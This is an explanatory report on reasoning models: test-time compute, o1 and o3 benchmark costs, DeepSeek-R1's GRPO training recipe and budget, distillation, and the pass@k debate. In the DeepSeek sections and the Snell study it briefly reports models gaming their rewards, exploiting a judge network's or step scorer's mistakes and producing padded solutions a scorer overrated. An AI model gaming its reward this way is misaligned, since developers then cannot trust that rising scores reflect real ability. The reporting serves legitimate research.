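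Voting discards correct answers that are in the minority. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%, but voting may still select a wrong answer that appears more often. Picking out the right one requires a scorer, which can be an automatic check or another model trained to judge answers.

OpenAI's results in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, show how much depends on the scorer. The company gave o1 further training in programming and entered it under the contest's rules, which allowed 50 submissions for each of six problems. The system wrote many programs for each problem and used test cases and a learned scorer to choose 50 to submit. It got 213 points, around the middle of the human field, compared with 156 if the 50 had been chosen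 at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 without any selection, which was above the threshold for a gold medal. So the model was already writing programs good enough for gold, but the scorer couldn't reliably identify them.

Long chains and repeated attempts also differ in speed. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Longer chains used tokens more efficiently, but voting among repeated attempts could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. This is because many attempts can run at the same time, while a single chain has to be written one token after another.

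### When more thinking beats a larger model

A month before o1 appeared, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* whether it is better to train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer. They used Google's PaLM 2-S* and 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. They chose mathematics because they expected extra thinking to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing conclusions from it.

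The model attempted each problem 2,048 times, and the researchers sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often it succeeded. They then compared using a scorer to search for a good solution against having the model revise its own answers.

Their scorer judged each step of a solution by estimating how likely the model was to reach the right answer from there. This makes beam search possible, a method in which the model writes several possible first steps, the scorer picks the most promising, and the model continues each of those in several ways, repeating this until the solutions are complete. Beam search did much better than writing complete answers and choosing among them when the compute budget was small, but often did worse when it was large. On easy problems, more searching lowered accuracy because it turned up solutions that the scorer overrated, such as ones padded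 with repetitive steps or cut down to a line or two. Beam search consistently helped on harder problems, where the model seldom found the right approach on its own, except at the hardest level, where no method helped much.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a follow-up, examines another weakness of scorers. A scorer trained on one model's answers often misjudges another model's, so the best search method depends on the scorer as well as the problem.

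Snell and colleagues trained the model to revise its answers by showing it sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. Each new attempt was a little more likely to be correct than the last. But the model also turned 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers used a vote or the scorer to choose from the whole sequence. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, because the first attempt was usually close. A mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked better on hard problems, where the first approach might be wrong altogether.

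Choosing the method based on a problem's difficulty gave the same accuracy as ordinary best-of-many sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for instance 64 answers instead of 256. That comparison excludes the 2,048 answers generated to estimate a problem's difficulty in these experiments.

Next they compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for pretraining and answering. The larger model costs 14 times as much to pretrain and 14 times as much per token to run. If the developer keeps the small model, it can spend all of that difference on longer answers. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for answering, a model M times smaller can multiply its test-time compute by

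M + 3 × (M − 1) × (pretraining tokens / answer tokens)

where answer tokens are all those the model would normally write over its working life. The result depends heavily on how much people use the model. For M = 14, the three cases in the study work out as follows.

| Answer tokens per pretraining token | Test-time compute available to the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times the usual amount |
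| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The compute saved by pretraining a smaller model allows much more thinking per answer if the model will write few answers, but most of that advantage disappears if it will write very many. In the experiments, the smaller model generally did better under light use, except on the hardest problems, while the larger model did better under heavy use on all but the easier ones. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining compute and thinking compute are not interchangeable one for one. Extra thinking can make up for a model's smaller size on problems within its reach, but problems beyond its reach require more pretraining.

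The comparison somewhat favored the small model, which had special training and a choice of methods, while the larger model gave a single answer with no extra help. The researchers also scaled up only the parameters and not the training data, which was known after Chinchilla to be a poor use of pretraining compute. However, they used simple methods that they expected others to improve, and o1 was a large improvement. Its RL training made the chain of thought itself better, which extends the range of problems it can solve.

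### The cost of one answer

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, so a 500-token answer cost 3 cents. If o1 wrote 50,000 tokens before answering, the cost rose to about $3. That was about 600 times the cost of a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, which was half a cent at $10 per million tokens.

Repeated attempts multiply the cost again. Taking a vote among 64 answers of 50,000 tokens would cost $192, and choosing the best of 1,000 would cost $3,000. That might be worth paying for a valuable problem, but a company answering a million questions a day would spend $3 million a day on one long answer per question, compared with $30,000 on short answers at the same price per token. This is a strong reason to use long chains of thought selectively, regardless of their effect on accuracy.

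### o3 and the ARC puzzles

Several of the results OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 were far above o1's. On the programming site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1,673 and o3 reached 2,727, which would rank it 175th in the world, according to *Scaling inference*. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that o3 also raised the record on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 25%.

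The most surprising result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models had done very badly, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. o1-preview scored 18%, just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14%, but took about ten times as long.

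ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of compute on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not published or trained on, and reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 335,000 | about $27 | 75.7% |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

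o3 used an average of about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so it didn't think for longer on each attempt at the higher setting. It made 171 times as many attempts, which reduced the failures from 24 puzzles to between 12 and 13. Each additional puzzle solved cost around $38,000, whereas ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

The dollar figures are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize now bases them on the price of a later model, o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens. The original figures work out to about $60 per million tokens, the same price as o1. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded some of them at the time.

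François Chollet, who created the puzzles, wrote in ARC Prize's analysis that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that the GPT models had never had. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", he wrote. If he meant training compute, the very slow progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4o supports his claim, but more test-time compute did raise GPT-4o's score substantially. GPT-4o scored between 5% and 9% when it answered directly, depending on the set. Earlier in 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had it write 2,048 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. As ARC Prize reported, he scored 43%, and his accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs. An ordinary model could therefore provide a good part of what looked like a new ability, given many attempts and a reliable way to check them.

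o3 also had practice. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare. In April 2025 OpenAI released a different model under the same name, which it hadn't trained directly on the puzzles and which had less test-time compute available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives it 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it often failed to return an answer at all. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, it scored under 3%. This was still a big advance on o1-preview's 18%, but much of the famous December result had depended on special training, unusual amounts of compute or both.

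Newer models have since surpassed these scores at far lower cost. By November 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in mid-2026, at $0.67 a puzzle. That is slightly more than o3's best score, for about a seven-thousandth of the price.

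### How much more training o3 had

When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) said that large-scale RL followed the same pattern as pretraining, in which more compute brings better performance. It reported that it had increased both RL training compute and the amount of thinking the model does while answering by "an additional order of magnitude", and still saw clear gains.

The statement is not entirely clear about what grew tenfold. Epoch AI thinks it was almost certainly the compute for RL alone, based on a chart OpenAI showed during the launch. The earliest version of o1 on that chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute but solved about 25% of AIME problems. If those figures covered total compute, including pretraining, a model with so little would have solved almost none.

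Even at ten times o1's RL compute, o3's may still have been small. Nobody outside OpenAI can say, because the company has never published o1's figure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that all companies were spending little on the RL stage, and that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". He was presumably guessing about his competitors. Epoch AI concludes that the RL stages of o1 and probably o3 used less compute than the largest pretraining runs, though perhaps not by many factors of ten.

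o3 may also have had a better base model than o1. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes it as quite likely that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If so, the RL stage accounts for only part of o3's lead over o1.

### Gains without a much larger base model

In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated how much additional pretraining would have matched o1's improvement, using a curve fitted to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA, the science test, a GPT model would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to match o1. Estimates from other tests and models were mostly around tenfold, but ranged from almost nothing to a hundredfold. Yet o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o.

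GPT-4.5 allows a rough check on this estimate, because OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. It scored 71% on GPQA, not far behind o1's 77%, but 37% on AIME, half of o1's 74%. The estimate therefore looks about right for science, but no one has shown that ten times the pretraining compute would be nearly enough to match o1 in competition mathematics.

Some of o1's advantage came from longer answers rather than from better training. Epoch AI tried to separate the two effects using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. Comparing it with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggests that training and extra thinking contributed about equally. But even without extended thinking, the newer model produced two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so the half credited to training includes some extra thinking. The comparison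 also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the older model with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

The gains were very uneven across subjects. In OpenAI's tests with a single answer, o1 compared with GPT-4o as follows.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 |
| GPQA, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
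| GPQA, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| GPQA, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |

The biggest improvements were in mathematics and physics, where a model can work towards an answer that can be checked automatically. Biology questions depend more on knowing facts, which thinking for longer doesn't supply. GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU, which left less room for improvement. Writing sometimes didn't improve at all. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

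Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a wider set of benchmarks. Reasoning models did far better than other models on competition mathematics but hardly better on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Whether answers are easy to check can't fully explain the pattern, because o1 also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for original answers to open questions. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, but benchmarks may overstate how widely reasoning helps. Their designers prefer questions with definite answers because they are easy to grade, and RL is also easiest to use on such questions.

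## DeepSeek-R1: the published recipe for training a reasoning model

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, gave the first detailed public account of how to train a comparable model. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1 for anyone to download and described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. AI companies rarely submit their models to outside review. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

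R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%. DeepSeek's method was evidently good enough to reach o1's level, though OpenAI may have used a different one.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Counting only those 37 billion, pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

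### How the algorithm works

DeepSeek used an RL algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the RL term for the model in training. GRPO repeats five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.
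3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Two limits stop the model from changing too much at once.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

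Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase

J = (1/G) × Σ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ]

G is the number of answers in the group, and Σ adds up the bracket over all of them. ρᵢ is the probability the model now gives to answer i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. These probabilities differ because DeepSeek's model wrote 8,192 answers at a time and then learned from them in 16 batches, changing a little after each batch. "Clip" moves any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of that range, and "min" takes the smaller of the two products. Together they remove the incentive to push an answer's probability further once it has moved far enough in the right direction.

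Dᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. If x is the reference copy's probability for the answer divided by the current model's, then Dᵢ = x − ln x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. β is the weight given to this drift. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, a very small weight, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

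Suppose the model writes four answers to 17 × 24 and one is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The table uses ε = 0.2 and assumes the model has changed somewhat since it wrote the answers.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Ratio ρ | Ratio used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
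| 408 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.52 |
| 428 | 0 | −0.58 | 1.05 | 1.05 | −0.61 |
| 488 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.46 |

The average of the products is 0.12, and the drift term is too small to matter. The correct answer has already become 30% more likely, and the wrong answer 488 has become 30% less likely. Both changes exceed the 20% limit, so training on this batch doesn't push either answer further. It still makes the other two wrong answers less likely.

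If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A correct answer therefore counts for more on a question the model usually gets wrong. If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek used a much looser limit than the one in this example. In the first RL stage for R1, it set ε to 10, so a good answer could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied. At that setting, the formula doesn't limit how much less likely a bad answer can become, because the lower bound is negative and a ratio can't fall below zero. DeepSeek found that a low ε discarded the training signal from too many tokens, while a high one could make training unstable.

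GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), by removing its critic, a second network trained to predict an answer's eventual reward from each point in the text. The critic is usually about as large as the model, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that removing it saves close to half the memory of a training run. The critic's task is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later discard what it has written. On a 16-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found PPO much worse than GRPO at the usual settings but nearly as good after careful tuning. GRPO therefore made this kind of training easier and less memory-intensive, but it probably wasn't essential to the result.

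Without a critic, training gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and still gets the right result, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. This misplaced credit averages out only over a very large number of attempts.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to the base model, without showing it any examples of good reasoning, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It prompted the model to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags properly.

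The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also avoided using another neural network to judge answers, because in long training runs models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the easier problems soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

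R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. Longer attempts were correct more often, so training reinforced them. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. This suggests the old limit had been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

As training went on, R1-Zero checked its work and tried other approaches more often. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. That count is weak evidence by itself, because longer answers contain more of every word. It is more interesting that "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". Kambhampati thinks it is too early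 to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model.

Another possible explanation is that V3-Base had already been trained on this kind of reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it says it didn't include them on purpose. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs, and that DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

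DeepSeek also applied the same kind of RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so its pretraining data could not have contained text from o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version, which shows that RL can produce gains without such text. However, the gain was far smaller than R1-Zero's, and it doesn't show how well V3-Base would have done with cleaner data.

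### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at solving problems, but its output was hard to read, mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and often didn't follow instructions about answer format. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains of thought. DeepSeek sampled these from R1-Zero, kept the correct ones, and had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a conversational style. This is why R1 tends to write "I" when it reasons. DeepSeek warns that it engineered this style and that it isn't a sign of humanlike intelligence.

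The second stage was RL much like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. A test on a smaller model suggested that this reward slightly reduced programming scores, but DeepSeek accepted the drop to make the chain of thought easier to read.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.

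The last stage was more RL, now with two kinds of reward. Automatic checks still scored answers to reasoning problems, while models trained to judge helpfulness and safety scored everything else. DeepSeek used those judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In an experiment with the helpfulness judge, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that such rewards were feasible only because the earlier stages had made the reasoning robust.

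| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

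The extra stages greatly improved the model's programming, instruction following and ability to write answers people would like. They did little for mathematics and made the model worse at GPQA. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. R1-Zero, which had learned from automatic checks alone, therefore already had most of R1's ability in mathematics and science.

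The results also held up on new problems. On AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, the model solved an average of 11.3 out of 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for the ordinary version of V3.

R1 also reasoned at greater length on harder problems. On mathematics contests from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

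### What it cost

DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1 on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* both assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3-Base | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Ordinary post-training of V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
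| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to $294,000, or 5.5% of the cost of pretraining. Measured in FLOP, the share was probably smaller, because generating text one token at a time uses a chip less efficiently than pretraining does. The total is consistent with Amodei's remark that companies were still spending little on RL.

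V3's ordinary post-training took only 0.2% as many chip-hours as its pretraining. R1's post-training used about 30 times as many chip-hours as V3's, which added only about 5% to the total. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 39.2% for V3 to 79.8% for R1. This comparison understates the effect of RL, because DeepSeek had already used an early R1-series model to teach V3 some reasoning.

The $294,000 figure excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. With V3 included, the total is about $5.9 million, and that covers only the successful runs. DeepSeek says V3's figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. R1's figure leaves out preparatory work with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips and several other experiments, some of which failed. Neither figure includes salaries, and the $10,000 for fine-tuning data covers chip time but not payment for human annotators.

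GPT-4.5's final training run cost around $390 million, over 60 times as much as V3 and R1 together. R1 matched GPT-4.5 on GPQA and scored more than twice as high on AIME 2024. But like o3-mini, R1 was much worse at factual recall. It got 30.1% on SimpleQA, less than half of GPT-4.5's score and not much better than V3's 24.9%.

### Teaching smaller models

DeepSeek also trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, without using RL. This is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, but did worse than GPT-4o on science questions.

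DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason as well through its own reinforcement learning as it could from examples generated by R1. It trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another copy on the examples.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
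| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy did better on every test and took less compute. It trained on each example two or three times, whereas the other copy had to generate over 5 million attempts. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, so training on them three times took around 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining. That figure covers only the distilled copy's training, and R1 had to be trained first.

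The 32-billion-parameter model was evidently large enough to reason at this level, since it could learn to do so from examples, but it didn't discover the same reasoning through its own attempts. The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain why. If a model solves a problem 16% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 94% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is 15%, and it learns nothing from most groups. A stronger base model therefore gets useful feedback on many more hard problems.

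DeepSeek's failures fit this explanation. DeepSeek first tried RL on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. But size can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialized in mathematics, also improved and was no larger than one of the models that failed. Success seems to depend on whether pretraining has made the model good enough at a subject to solve some problems already.

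DeepSeek says the mathematics and code in V3-Base's training data enabled it to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. Researchers disagree about whether RL also teaches a model to solve problems it could never have solved before. Either way, R1 depended on a large pretraining run, and so did the small models trained on its outputs. DeepSeek concluded that further progress may require both stronger base models and more RL.

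Two other methods, both more elaborate, also failed. One used a scorer that rated each step of a solution rather than just the result, like the one Snell and colleagues used for search. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the scorer. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a good enough network to guide the search.

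### What later open models changed

One researcher told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from R1. By the end of that year, most new large language models reasoned without being prompted to, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* (2025).

Many developers avoided the expense of training a reasoning model from a base model by starting with one of DeepSeek's distilled models and then adding RL. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, lists several such projects. Skywork-OR1, for example, started from the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen and trained on 105,000 problems. Others started from a base model, as Xiaomi did with its 7-billion-parameter MiMo.

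Researchers also fixed weaknesses in GRPO, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. One version, Dr. GRPO, no longer divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. If eight are correct, each has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it.

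Another version, DAPO, drops questions that the model never solves and lets good answers gain more probability before the limit applies. It also gives every token equal weight. Common versions of GRPO first average over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than one in a short wrong answer, which may have encouraged models to write needlessly long answers.

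MiniMax, another Chinese company, used more computing power for RL than DeepSeek did for R1. It trained its M1 model with RL for three weeks on 512 H800s, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). That came to about 258,000 chip-hours and $530,000, or 1.8 times R1's total. M1 uses 46 billion parameters per token, and before RL, MiniMax continued pretraining an earlier model on 7.5 trillion tokens. If its chips were as productive as DeepSeek's, that pretraining took roughly 1.7 million chip-hours, and RL added about 15%. The true share is lower because this estimate leaves out the earlier model's original pretraining. RL may therefore have taken a somewhat larger share than in R1, but it was still small compared with pretraining.

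DeepSeek changed its recipe more radically for V4, released as a preview in 2026. It first trained separate specialist models for different subjects, each with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, and then combined them into one model through distillation. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical blog post, reports more than ten specialists. During distillation, the combined model generates its own answers, and the specialists provide the probabilities they assign to possible tokens at each point. This gives the model guidance on every token, whereas GRPO gives a single score for the whole answer. Distillation, which DeepSeek had used with R1 to make small, cheap models, became the final stage of training its flagship.

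DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed to generate long answers, which helps with both RL and serving customers. At a length of a million tokens, V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. Pretraining compute grew, however. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which comes to at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as V3.

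## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what pretraining gave?

During RL, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The newly solved problems may have been beyond V3-Base, or V3-Base may have been able to solve most of them occasionally and RL made it do so reliably. Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because a problem the model solves once in fifty tries counts almost the same as one it never solves. Researchers have therefore compared models before and after RL by giving both many tries at each problem.

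### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures how many problems a model can solve given 256 attempts at each.

On a hypothetical test of ten problems, an RL-trained model has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each of six problems and never solves the other four. Its base model can solve nine of the ten, but has only a 5% chance per attempt on each. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

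| Attempts (k) | RL-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 60% | 50% |
| 64 | 60% | 87% |
| 256 | 60% | 90% |

The RL-trained model is twelve times as accurate as the base model with one attempt, but the base model can solve nine problems and the RL-trained model only six. If those six are all among the base model's nine, RL has made the model much more useful without enabling it to solve any new problems.

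In a real test nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, a problem with 4 correct answers out of 256 has a pass@64 of 69%.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the argument with an experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS. They compared open models with RL-trained versions of the same models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama on six sets of problems ranging from school arithmetic to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and questions about images.

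The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and overtook them with more. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

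| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the test problems nearly tripled, but the model could solve about 43 fewer of them in 256 attempts. The first 150 training steps raised accuracy by 15 points and lowered coverage, the share of problems solved in 256 attempts, by less than 1 point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4. By then the model had trained on each problem about 29 times, so training on too few problems may explain part of the drop in coverage.

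On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL narrows a model's output to solutions it could already find. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested, presumably because the examples contained methods it would not have found by itself.

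RL plausibly brings out ability the base model already has, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its attempts fail. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that no algorithm in GRPO's family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

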